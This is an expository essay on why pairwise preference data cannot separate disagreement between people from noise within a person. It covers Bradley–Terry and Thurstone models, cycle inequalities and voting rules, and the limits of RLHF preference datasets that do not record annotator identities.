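Economists use random utility to model both disagreement between people and noise within one person. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) notes that the randomness may lie in one person's assessments, or in differences among people if different people answer on each occasion. He and Natenzon (2024) apply one model of random choice to the market shares of competing products, including cars, and to noise in individuals' decisions. In the market-share application, consumers are perfectly rational but have different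 tastes.

For example, if items A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1 and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model, then A beats B with probability 3/5, A beats C with probability 3/4, and B beats C with probability 2/3.

We can build the matching population by drawing each person's ranking from the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the ranking from the top down, picking each item from those left with probability proportional to its strength. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) shows that repeated selection from the top down gives a Plackett–Luce distribution whenever the choices satisfy Luce's axiom.

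| Ranking | Calculation | Share | People out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 3/6 × 2/3 | 1/3 | 20 |
| ACB | 3/6 × 1/3 | 1/6 | 10 |
| BAC | 2/6 × 3/4 | 1/4 | 15 |
| BCA | 2/6 × 1/4 | 1/12 | 5 |
| CAB | 1/6 × 3/5 | 1/10 | 6 |
| CBA | 1/6 × 2/5 | 1/15 | 4 |

Out of 60 people, 20 + 10 + 6 = 36 rank A above B, which is 3/5. 45 rank A above C, which is 3/4, and 40 rank B above C, which is 2/3. These are the Bradley–Terry probabilities, even though each person always ranks the options the same way.

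The match holds for any strengths and any number of items. As someone's ranking is built from the top, when the first of items i and j is picked, the odds that it is i rather than j are the ratio of their strengths, whatever other items remain. By the same reasoning, the two populations also match when people choose a favourite from three or more items, so larger sets of options don't help to tell them apart.

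Suppose the items are films and a cinema must choose one to show. If everyone is noisy, A has the highest score for everyone, so the cinema can show A without neglecting any group. If people have fixed rankings, A is the favourite of only half of them. Asking each person about all three pairs would distinguish the two populations, because a noisy person would give a circular set of answers, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, one time in five, while a person with a fixed ranking would never do so. But if each person compares only one pair, no circle can appear in the data.

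A continuous range of populations between these extremes produces the same table. If a share λ of people have fixed rankings in the proportions above and the rest answer afresh each time, the variance of p is λ × P(1 − P) for every pair. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the share of the disagreement that is between people also rises from 0 to 1, but every pair probability stays the same.

### One judge many times or many judges once

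Researchers have treated disagreement between people and noise within a person alike since the beginnings of the subject. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* gave a formula for how often an observer judges one thing to be heavier, better or more excellent than another. Thurstone assumed that the impression a specimen of handwriting makes on the same person varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value, and that the person picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at the time.

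Thurstone's formula divides the gap between the most common values of the two impressions by the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions. The correlated probit model has the same form, but its spread is across people. In Thurstone's basic case, Case I, the spread is across occasions, and a single observer has to compare every pair often enough to give a proportion.

Case II applies the same equation to a group in which each judge compares every pair once. Thurstone defined the scale so that a single observer's impressions were normally distributed, but for a group he had to assume that the excellence different people saw in a specimen was normally distributed too. He thought this assumption was probably safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting or English compositions, but acceptable in practice unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices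 for or against particular elements".

That exception covers opposed camps, which the proportions may not reveal. Each of Thurstone's judges compared all the pairs, so an investigator who kept the judges' names could have checked whether the same people always sided together. His equation uses only the proportion for each pair and discards the record of who chose what. In a later paper, *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, he again treated showing a pair repeatedly to one person as equivalent to showing it once to each member of a group. In both cases he expected a slight majority for the slightly better specimen.

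Most groups probably combine the two cases, because people differ in lasting ways and also waver. Heckman and Willis modelled this for employment by dividing the unobserved influences on a woman's decision to work into a permanent part and a temporary part. Let ρ be the permanent part's share of the total variance. When both parts are normally distributed and half the women work, the distribution of p has a single peak in the middle if ρ is below one half, is flat if ρ is one half, and is U-shaped if ρ is above one half. Half the women work in all three cases, so one year of data gives no information about ρ.

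### Types of people or types of occasion

With two Bradley–Terry types and five or more items, the pair table typically determines each type's scores and weight. But even then, a type's weight could be either the share of people who belong to that type or the share of occasions on which each person chooses according to it.

In the five-item population used to prove that theorem, 30 per cent of people choose item 2 over item 4 with probability 0.333 and the other 70 per cent do so with probability 0.727, so the pair probability is 0.609. If instead everyone were alike, and before each question each person adopted the first group's scores with probability 0.3 and the second group's with probability 0.7, the pair probability would still be 0.609. The other nine entries in the table would also stay the same.

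The variance of p for this pair is 0.033 if people keep their types and zero if they draw a type again for each choice. If each person instead draws a ranking according to their type's scores and keeps it for life, the variance is 0.238, the largest value possible for this pair probability. An investigator could therefore know both types' scores exactly and still not know whether any two people have lastingly different preferences.

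A person might well switch between sets of scores, preferring short replies at work and long ones at home. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) cites a study by Einav and colleagues in which a single attitude to risk could explain the choices of only about 30 per cent of people across all six areas of personal finance studied.

Liang considers how an analyst can separate different preferences from mistakes in the inconsistent choices of one person or a population. In one example, diners choose from menus drawn from ten dishes. When frog legs are also on the menu, the diners infer that the chef is skilled and choose dishes that are hard to prepare. Otherwise they choose easy ones. They sometimes make mistakes in both cases. A single ranking can explain about 47 per cent of the choices on average, and two rankings can explain 93 per cent. A third adds only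 about three percentage points, which suggests two real preferences and some error. But every diner has both preferences, and which one applies depends on whether frog legs are on the menu.

Liang's method penalizes each additional preference and each unexplained choice. With enough data, it recovers the right number of preferences if they differ sufficiently and people make few mistakes. But the method needs menus of more than two dishes. When people choose between pairs, any ranking and its reverse together explain every possible answer, so two preferences always explain all of the data, whether the minority votes come from a second preference or from mistakes. Liang also acknowledges that multiple preferences and mistakes cannot always be separated, even conceptually.

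### How long a preference lasts

Whether a difference counts as lasting depends on the period the investigator cares about. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball represents an event such as having a job.

A person's decision to work in a given year can be modelled as drawing a red ball from an urn. Everyone may have the same urn, so that people are identical and their draws differ only by chance. Each person may have a different urn, so that the differences between people are permanent. People may start with the same urn but add red balls whenever they draw one, so that working in one year makes work more likely in the next. Or the contents of the urns may change at random over time, regardless of what people draw. In this last case, a person's past draws help to predict the next one, but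 old draws help less than recent ones.

If each person draws only once, all four arrangements can give the same share of red balls. Heckman notes that Ben-Porath's two extremes both fit data of this kind, and that telling the arrangements apart requires histories of the same individuals. He also reports that accident researchers had tried and failed to separate lasting differences between people from the effects of earlier accidents using only the distribution of the number of accidents per person.

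In his data on married women, Heckman found that the unobserved differences between the women were not permanent. Choices became less closely related as the time between them grew. For women past their childbearing years, earlier employment affected current employment even after he allowed for these differences. If he handled the differences badly, the estimated effect was much too large.

Preferences that drift can be firm over a week but look random over a year. Suppose everyone has a definite preference between A and B in any given week, with 60 per cent preferring A. Each week, one person in ten draws a new preference, which is for A with probability 0.6.

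| Time between two answers by the same person | Chance that they match |
|---|---|
| Less than a week | 100% |
| One week | 95% |
| Ten weeks | 69% |
| One year | 52% |

After a year, a person agrees with their earlier self about as often as with a stranger. A service could use someone's answers to personalise its replies well for the next few days, but would gain almost nothing from them a year later. The pair probability is 0.6 every week, so single answers would not reveal the drift even if each one were dated.

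### When some people have no preference

People who choose only because the form requires an answer add a further ambiguity. Saravanan and colleagues assume that anyone without a preference on a given occasion flips a fair coin. This leaves two unknowns for each pair: α, the share of answers given without a preference, and the variance across people of p, which now includes the effect of any coin flips.

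Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly which combinations of the two are compatible with a given pair probability P. Their scale counts a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, which makes their measure of persistent disagreement four times the variance of p. In terms of p, their result is that α can be anything from zero to twice the minority's share, and that for each α the variance can be anything from zero to

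P(1 − P) − α/4.

The limit on α arises because coin flips favour both options equally. With a 60–40 split in favour of A, at most 40 per cent of the answers can be flips that came out for B. An equal number of flips would have come out for A, so at most 80 per cent of all answers can be flips.

Coin flips limit the variance between people because they add noise within each person. Someone who has no preference with probability a chooses A with some probability p between a/2 and 1 − a/2, so p(1 − p) is at least a/4. Within-person noise therefore averages at least α/4 across the population, and at most P(1 − P) − α/4 remains for disagreement between people.

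For a 60–40 split, the second limit is 0.24 − α/4. All these populations fit:

| Population | Answers without a preference (α) | Variance of p |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference each time, and it is for A 60% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 60% always prefer A, 40% always prefer B | 0 | 0.24 |
| 45% always prefer A, 25% always prefer B, 30% never have a preference | 0.3 | 0.165 |
| 20% always prefer A, 80% never have a preference | 0.8 | 0.04 |
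| Everyone prefers A 20% of the time and otherwise has no preference | 0.8 | 0 |

In the last two rows, nobody ever prefers B, although B receives 40 per cent of the votes. Mixing populations of these kinds can produce all the other allowed combinations.

The range of possible explanations is widest for an even split, where α can be as high as 1 and the variance as high as 0.25. It narrows as the majority grows, and only a unanimous result leaves a single explanation. With a 95–5 split, at most 10 per cent of answers can be coin flips, and the variance is at most 0.0475.

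Saravanan and colleagues also prove that any combination allowed for one pair can occur alongside any combination allowed for each of the others. This result depends on their very general model, which allows inconsistent preferences, such as firmly preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If the investigator assumes that everyone has a consistent ranking, other pairs may rule out some of the combinations, but they don't always do so. In the example with strengths 3, 2 and 1, people with consistent rankings can account for none or all of the disagreement on all three pairs.

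### What follows for decisions

A developer can correct for minority votes or personalise, but can also ask for more information, which makes sense if people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues extend their result about guessing between two populations with the same pair table to rules that choose among these actions. If no action is right in both populations, a rule's probability of acting wrongly in one plus its probability of acting wrongly in the other is at least 1, whatever the sample size.

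For example, a developer could personalise whenever the minority gets more than 35 per cent of the votes. With a 60–40 split and plenty of answers, this rule would almost always personalise. It would be right if there were two lasting camps and wrong if everyone had the same wavering preference. Raising the threshold to 45 per cent would reverse both results. The error probabilities for the two populations can also add up to more than 1, because a rule that asks for more information would be wrong in both.

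Saravanan and colleagues illustrated this with simulated pairs of three kinds, one for each action. They gave all three kinds the same set of pair probabilities and generated 512 single answers for each pair. A rule that used only these answers did about as well as guessing. Because they designed the three kinds to look alike, the simulation is not independent evidence for the theorem.

Assuming that people without a preference choose by a fair coin makes the investigator's task easier. If they instead tend to pick the first reply they see, or the longer one, their votes shift the pair probability. If 40 per cent of people have no preference but choose the first reply three times out of four, and the rest split evenly, the first reply would get 60 per cent of the votes. Single answers would not show that this majority came from a habit.

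A lasting difference between people also need not be a difference in taste. Saravanan and colleagues point out that people may consistently give different answers because they understand the task differently, for instance if some judge replies on accuracy and others on politeness. Asking the same people again would help separate lasting differences from noise, and letting people decline to choose would show how many have no preference, but neither would explain why the lasting differences exist.

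## What the pair probabilities can still test and bound

An exact table of pair probabilities rules out many populations, even when it cannot identify a single one. Some tables are impossible if everyone shares one set of Bradley–Terry scores, and some are impossible if each person has a consistent ranking. A table compatible with both assumptions still limits the share of people who can hold each ranking.

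### Testing for a single Bradley–Terry type

If everyone belongs to one Bradley–Terry type, odds multiply along a chain. The same condition can be written so that it treats all three items alike:

pᵢⱼ × pⱼₖ × pₖᵢ = pᵢₖ × pₖⱼ × pⱼᵢ.

The left side is the chance that three separate answers form the circle i over j, j over k, k over i, and the right side is the chance of the reverse circle. Dividing the left side by the right gives the product of three odds, e^(θᵢ − θⱼ) × e^(θⱼ − θₖ) × e^(θₖ − θᵢ), which is 1 because the scores cancel. Hamilton and colleagues trace the condition on the odds to a 1955 paper by Good and credit Luce and Suppes (1965) with the version about circles, known as the product rule.

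Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.7. The probabilities for the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A multiply to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and those for the reverse cycle multiply to 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063. A single Bradley–Terry type would make these two products equal, so it cannot produce this table. A single type that fitted the first two probabilities would choose A over C with probability 0.845, not 0.7.

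A table that satisfies the product rule for all triples always fits a single type. If item A has a score of 0 and every other item i has a score θᵢ equal to the logarithm of its odds against A, the rule for the triple A, i and j implies that the log odds for i over j equal θᵢ − θⱼ. An investigator therefore needs to check only the triples that include A, which means one for three items, six for five and 4,851 for a hundred.

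She also needs data on pairs that form a closed loop. If people compared only A with B, B with C and C with D, she could find scores that match any three shares exactly. Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their tests can't detect a misfit when the compared pairs form a tree, a network without loops. Their main results concern answers that record the size of a preference as well as its direction.

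When people compare every pair equally often, many small violations can be detectable together. In Singh and Davidov's analysis, the smallest detectable violation per pair shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items, so a test on 10,000 items can detect violations about a tenth as large as a test on 100 items can. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) analyzes the worst-case performance of a test for the Bradley–Terry model itself.

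### Why a failed test does not prove that there are types

At least three quite different populations produce the table in which every probability is 0.7:

- 70 per cent of people always rank the items ABC and 30 per cent always rank them CBA.
- 40 per cent always rank them ABC and 60 per cent have no preference and toss a coin.
- Everyone prefers A to B and B to C, but gives the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time.

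The third population has only one type, but it fails the test because people make mistakes equally often on every pair, whereas the Bradley–Terry model predicts fewer mistakes on A against C than on the two closer pairs. More generally, identical people who each choose i over j with probability pᵢⱼ can reproduce any table, so a table alone cannot prove that people differ.

Statisticians use models of this unrestricted kind. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, give every pair its own number mᵢⱼ and set the chance that i beats j to σ(mᵢⱼ). The Bradley–Terry model is the special case mᵢⱼ = θᵢ − θⱼ. If the numbers can take any values, the model fits every table exactly, so Lee and Chen limit the complexity of the whole set to avoid fitting noise.

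Lee and Chen apply the model to professional matches in the video game StarCraft II, where the items are players and the answers are match results. Stochastic transitivity requires that, if one player ranks above another, any third player is at least as likely to beat the lower-ranked one as the higher-ranked one. In the model that predicted results best, more than 70 per cent of triples of players violated this condition. Lee and Chen attribute such violations to the game's many strategies, as one strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Match results don't depend on anyone's tastes, so these violations can't be evidence of different types of judge.

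To infer types from a misfit, an investigator has to assume something about how one person chooses. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, any violation of the product rule implies more than one type. A weaker assumption is weak stochastic transitivity, which says that someone who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time. Under this assumption, a population of a single type can't produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A.

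Majority preferences in a group can form a cycle even when each person ranks the items consistently. If a third of people rank the items ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. An investigator who saw only these proportions, and assumed that no individual's choice probabilities form such a cycle, could conclude that people differ, but not how.

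### Testing for consistent rankings

Consider the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Someone with a fixed ranking can't agree with all three, because that would be a circle. Nor can they reject all three, because that would be a circle in the other direction. Every ranking agrees with one or two of them, so for any population with fixed rankings

1 ≤ p(A over B) + p(B over C) + p(C over A) ≤ 2.

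These are the cycle inequalities, also called triangle inequalities. The next table applies them, and the tests already described, to five sets of probabilities.

| A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | One Bradley–Terry type? | Identical people with weakly transitive choices? | Fixed rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 1.56 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.70 | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
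| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.20 | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.40 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The third and fourth rows show that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the cycle inequalities imply the other, as *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* also notes.

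If everyone has a firm answer to each of the three questions, the amount by which the sum exceeds 2 is the smallest possible share of people with circular preferences, because they can add 3 to the sum and everyone else adds at most 2. This minimum share is 20 per cent in the fourth row and 40 per cent in the fifth.

A violation also rules out every mixture of Bradley–Terry types, however many, because each type gives the same pair probabilities as some population with fixed rankings. It rules out people who draw a new ranking for every question too, so researchers can apply the test to one person's repeated answers. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision* used five items in each category and offered each of the ten pairs 15 times. People with this damage often changed their answers, but the researchers concluded that their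 preferences were transitive at any given moment.

Passing the test doesn't show that people have fixed rankings, because the identical people who make mistakes 30 per cent of the time also pass it, as the second row shows.

With up to five items, the cycle inequalities are also sufficient, so if every triple satisfies them, some population with fixed rankings produces the table. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits this result to Dridi (1980), who also proved that it fails for six or more items.

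An example with three film series, each with an original and a sequel, shows why. Everyone prefers each original to the sequels in the other two series. Within each series, half of people prefer the sequel to the original, and people split evenly on every other pair. Every triple of these six films satisfies the cycle inequalities.

But suppose someone prefers the sequel to the original in both series 1 and series 2. They would rank sequel 1 above original 1, original 1 above sequel 2, sequel 2 above original 2, and original 2 above sequel 1, which is circular. Each person can therefore prefer the sequel in at most one series, so the shares who prefer the sequel can't add up to more than 100 per cent across the three series. Here they add up to 150 per cent, so no population with fixed rankings fits. This limit is an example of a fence inequality.

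The number of conditions grows very quickly with the number of items. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) reports that nobody has a complete list for more than seven items, and that the list for eight contains at least 488,602,996 inequalities. *A necessary but insufficient condition for the stochastic binary choice problem* generalises one known family of conditions and gives a counterexample showing that even the larger family is insufficient.

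An investigator can still test a particular table without the list. Davis-Stober and colleagues do this by treating the population as a flow through a network. A ranking can be built from the bottom up by adding one item at a time to a set that starts empty. Each ranking is a path through the possible sets, and a population is a flow of people along these paths. The share who prefer i to j is the total flow along the steps that add i to a set already containing j.

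With eight items there are 1,024 steps, and a computer can either find nonnegative flows, one for each step, that reproduce the 28 pair probabilities or establish that none exist. The number of steps still grows exponentially, to about 10 million for 20 items.

### Bounds on the share who hold each ranking

If a table is compatible with fixed rankings, Sher and colleagues use linear programming to bound the share of people who hold each one. The unknowns are the shares of all n! rankings, which cannot be negative, must add up to 1 and must reproduce the observed probabilities. The program finds the smallest and largest possible total share of any chosen set of rankings under these constraints. The method also works when people have compared only some of the pairs, although the bounds are then usually wider.

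For the table in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C with probability 0.7, the bounds are:

| Group | Smallest share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the items ABC | 40% | 70% |
| Hold any one of the other five rankings | 0% | 30% |
| Like A best | 40% | 70% |
| Like B best | 0% | 30% |
| Like C best | 0% | 30% |

A is the most common favourite in every population that fits the pair probabilities, so a cinema could choose A to please the largest group without knowing the shares. The bounds hold only if people answer according to their rankings. If everyone ranks the items ABC but makes mistakes 30 per cent of the time, the true share for ABC is 100 per cent, well outside the bounds.

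With three items, asking other people for their favourite of the three removes the remaining uncertainty, and nobody has to answer twice. Suppose 50 per cent name A, 20 per cent B and 30 per cent C. The 70 per cent who prefer B to C rank the items ABC, BAC or BCA. Subtracting the 20 per cent who like B best leaves only ABC, so its share is 50 per cent. The same method gives the share of every other ranking.

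With four or more items, choices from every possible set don't determine the share of each preference type, but Sher and colleagues show that they determine how many people rank each item first, second, third and so on. They also determine how many people would gain from a change of menu. If a cinema showing films A, B and C replaces C with D, the people who gain are those who would choose D from all four films, and the people who lose are those who would choose C.

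Assuming that people want more of every desirable feature doesn't solve the problem either. Sher and colleagues prove that the shares remain undetermined whenever four or more items are each better than the others in some respect and worse in another. A record of the same person's choices from every pair does solve it, provided that their ranking doesn't change between choices.

### Separating mistakes from several preferences

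Sher and colleagues assume that nobody makes mistakes. Liang allows for mistakes but tries to find only how many different rankings are behind the choices. Her method adds a ranking only if it explains enough answers that the other rankings don't.

For this to find the right number K, the rankings must differ visibly in the data. Liang measures this by looking for groups of K answers that fewer than K rankings could not explain. In such a group every answer names a different item, and all K of these items were available each time. For example, if three people choose A, B and C from the set {A, B, C}, at least three rankings are needed to explain them. Let d be the number of separate groups of this kind divided by the number of answers, which is at most 1/K, and let p be the chance of a mistake. With enough data, the method finds K if the investigator requires each ranking to explain a share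 of answers between p and

d(1 − p)ᴷ.

This is possible only if d(1 − p)ᴷ is at least p. Even with the largest possible d, mistakes must therefore affect at most about 10 per cent of answers with five rankings, and about 5 per cent with ten.

Liang applies the method to the milk purchases of 500 Danish households, data that Crawford and Pendakur had analysed. Each household contributes one observation, a choice from many possible combinations of six kinds of milk. One ranking leaves 179 purchases unexplained and two leave 79. Five explain them all, but the fifth accounts for only about eight purchases. An analyst who expects mistakes in about 5 per cent of purchases might require each ranking to explain at least 25, and would then find three preferences.

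Comparisons of two items can't support a result like this. Every answer agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse, so the method never finds more than two preferences.

Suppose 60 per cent of answers to every pair agree with the ranking ABC. An investigator who requires a ranking to explain more than 40 per cent of answers finds one preference with frequent mistakes, but if she requires less, she finds two opposed preferences. Liang's conditions hold in both cases, so the result depends on the rate of mistakes she assumed beforehand.

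Knowing the number of rankings doesn't always reveal what they are. Liang proves that whenever three or more rankings explain a set of choices, a different group of the same number of rankings also explains them, even if nobody makes mistakes. Two rankings can be the unique pair that explains the choices only if each one's favourite is the other's least favourite. She shows that an analyst can recover the rankings if the data also record the context of each choice and people rarely make mistakes.

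### Which collective choices the table settles

A group may need to choose a winner even if nobody knows the shares. Some voting rules need only the pair table:

- **Borda** gives an item one point for each item that a voter ranks below it, so its average score is the sum of its pair probabilities.
- **Copeland** counts how many other items each item beats by a majority.
- **Kemeny** chooses the ranking that disagrees with voters least often, counted over all voters and all pairs.

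Finding the Kemeny ranking can take a very long time when there are many items, but it doesn't need any more data.

Plurality and instant runoff need information that the table doesn't contain. Plurality elects the item with the most first choices. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the item with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Suppose half the voters in one population rank the items ABC and half CBA, while in another population half rank them BAC and half CAB. Every pair probability is one half in both populations, so Borda, Copeland and Kemeny tie all three items in both. But under plurality and instant runoff, A and C tie for first place in the first population, while B and C tie in the second.

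These two populations also show that Borda is the only rule awarding points by rank that the table determines. Suppose a rule gives s₁ points for first place, s₂ for second and s₃ for third. In the first population, A averages (s₁ + s₃)/2 points and B averages s₂. In the second, these scores are reversed. Both populations have the same table, so a rule that depends only on the table must give A and B equal scores. Therefore s₂ must be halfway between s₁ and s₃, as it is under Borda.

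The rules can disagree without any ties. Here are two populations of 100 voters in which B beats A by 51 to 49, and both A and B beat C by 55 to 45:

| Rule | 49 ABC, 45 CBA, 6 BAC | 51 BAC, 45 CAB, 4 ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | B |
| Copeland | B | B |
| Kemeny | B | B |
| Plurality | A | B |
| Instant runoff | A | B |

Questions about more than two candidates still can't determine the plurality winner unless they cover every candidate. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024) prove this for any number of questions in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, and they show something similar for instant runoff. With ten candidates, even asking voters about nine at a time would not be enough.

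Borda scores are average win rates, so they are still meaningful when choices are noisy or cyclic. Lee and Chen use such scores to identify the strongest players where no overall ranking exists. But a win rate doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer one option to another, and the pair probabilities don't determine average utility.

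## Preference datasets that do not record who answered

The results so far concern people who each answer one comparison. Organisations that collect comparisons to train language models often have each annotator, a person who judges replies, work through many pairs. If the stored data don't record which answers came from the same annotator, they are called annotator-agnostic, and even an unlimited amount of them gives no more information than one answer per person would.

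### How removing identities removes information

Suppose 100 annotators each judge 50 pairs in which a detailed reply competes with a concise one, and 3,000 of their 5,000 answers favour the detailed reply. An analyst who knows who gave each answer can count each person's choices. If every annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the detailed reply each time, most will have picked it between 23 and 37 times. If 60 annotators always prefer the detailed reply and 40 always prefer the concise one, 60 will have picked the detailed reply every time and 40 never. Without identities, the analyst has 3,000 votes out of 5,000 in both cases, and can't tell whether the same people cast the minority votes each time.

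The same happens with any set of questions. Linked answers add information because they show how often one person gives two particular answers, which an analyst can count only by knowing which records came from the same person. A record without an identity contains only a pair and an answer. If annotators receive their pairs at random, the shares approach the pair table as the number of annotators grows, and the analyst learns nothing more. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore call it impossible to recover the true distribution of annotators' preferences without identities.

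Anonymous answers from a few busy annotators can give a less precise estimate than the same number of answers from different people. If the 100 annotators belong to two firm camps, the standard error of the 60 per cent share is 4.9 percentage points, because the estimate is based on only 100 people. With 5,000 different people it would be 0.7 points. An analyst who doesn't know how many people answered can't tell which figure applies.

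An identifier helps only if it refers to the same person from one prompt to the next. If a file restarts the numbering at "annotator 1" for every pair, researchers can see how the votes on each pair split but can't link a person's answers across pairs. Without identifiers, they may still be able to link some answers, for instance if the file happens to keep the records in the order in which each person worked.

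### What the records contain

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which each record has a conversation, two alternatives for the assistant's final reply, and a label for the preferred one. Annotators judged half of the comparisons by which reply was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. When developers train one model on both halves, its input doesn't include the criterion the annotator applied. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input, and it treats the annotator's identity as another example.

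Training can discard identities even when the researchers know who took part. PRISM is a collection of feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a PRISM example to illustrate the standard way of training a language model on comparisons. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is, one model names Jacob Zuma, another names Cyril Ramaphosa, and the person prefers the second answer. The training formula has one term for this record, containing only the question, the preferred answer and the other answer, so training does not distinguish between participants, whatever else PRISM's files contain.

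Some datasets have several votes for each pair. The table gives figures for the four that Halpern and colleagues chose. The majority share is the average proportion of votes on the winning side of a pair. The last column gives the calculated average if every vote were a fair coin toss.

| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Majority share | Majority share from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 69% |
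| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 69–75% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | about 65% |
| PersonalLLM (votes from scoring models) | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 62% |

Small groups produce lopsided votes by chance. If three people each toss a coin, they all agree a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one, so the majority share averages 75 per cent. The 74 per cent for HelpSteer2 is therefore no evidence that its annotators agree more often than chance, but the 84 per cent for Reddit TL;DR is evidence that its annotators do. MultiPref's figure is lower than coin tosses would give, probably because its annotators could record ties or degrees of preference.

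Many datasets don't even record how the votes split. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers typically reduce several votes to the majority's choice, so a three-to-one vote looks the same as a unanimous one.

A vote for one reply also doesn't show that the voter objected to the other. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three replies to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged each of 107 prompts. On 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two replies were acceptable to two or more of the three judges, and a method that keeps one winner would discard all but one of them. Chua and colleagues attribute this to legitimate differences of outlook, such as whether to date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But the participants accepted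 65 per cent of all replies, and if each had done so at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The result shows that forced choices hide a good deal of tolerance, but it isn't evidence of lasting viewpoints.

### Pooling across pairs

Four votes give a poor estimate of the population's preference on one pair. If 60 per cent of the population prefers reply A, four annotators will tie 35 per cent of the time and favour B 18 per cent of the time. Developers therefore train a reward model instead of estimating each pair's probability separately. The model scores each reply based on its text, and it learns about one pair from similar pairs.

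In the simplest case Liu and colleagues describe, a language model turns the prompt and reply into a list of numbers (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two replies' numbers. A standard reward model fits one set of weights for everybody, while the random-coefficient model has the same form but gives each person their own weights.

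Pooling judgments across pairs adds an ambiguity that doesn't arise when the investigator knows the choice probability for each pair. Suppose 1,000 pairs each have a long and a short reply, one annotator judges each pair, and 600 choose the long reply. This could happen because 60 per cent of people would prefer the long reply in every pair, or because everyone would prefer it in 600 pairs and the short one in the other 400, since some questions need a long answer. If the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds of question, it predicts 60 per cent for every pair in both cases.

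A second vote on each pair, from a different person, would distinguish these cases. The two votes would agree 52 per cent of the time in the first case and always in the second. Datasets with several votes per pair can therefore show how much people disagree about a pair, even if they don't record who voted, but not whether the same people are in the minority from one prompt to the next.

The shares can also describe the wrong population. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) note in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that Anthropic lets crowdworkers talk to its models about any topic they like. If the crowdworkers also judge the replies to their own prompts, prompts are not randomly assigned to judges, and without identities an analyst can't correct for this by comparing how the same people judge other topics.

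### Why the data don't determine the average score

A developer who must train one model for everyone might want it to produce the replies with the highest average score across people. The standard method doesn't do this, because its fitted scores rank replies by average win rate, or Borda count. No other method can do it reliably from data that don't record who answered, because the share of answers favoring each reply doesn't show how strongly people on each side feel.

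Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80 per cent of the total and each loses 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 per cent are low-income students who each gain 10. The average effect of mentioning it is −0.8 + 2, a gain of 1.2. If the low-income students gained only 2 units each, the average would be −0.8 + 0.4, a loss of 0.4. In both cases 80 per cent of votes go against mentioning the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, no algorithm can always rank the options by average utility.

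In that example each person always picks the option they prefer, so their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, strength does affect choices, because a person with a small score gap often changes their answer and one with a large gap rarely does. But averaging over people hides the strength again. The table shows four populations in which 60 per cent of answers favour A.

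| Population | Average score gap |
|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.6 | 0.41 in favour of A |
| 75% choose A with probability 0.799, 25% with probability 0.003 | 0.42 in favour of B |
| 75% choose A with probability 0.800, 25% have a gap of 10 in favour of B | 1.46 in favour of B |
| 75% choose A with probability 0.467, 25% have a gap of 10 in favour of A | 2.40 in favour of A |

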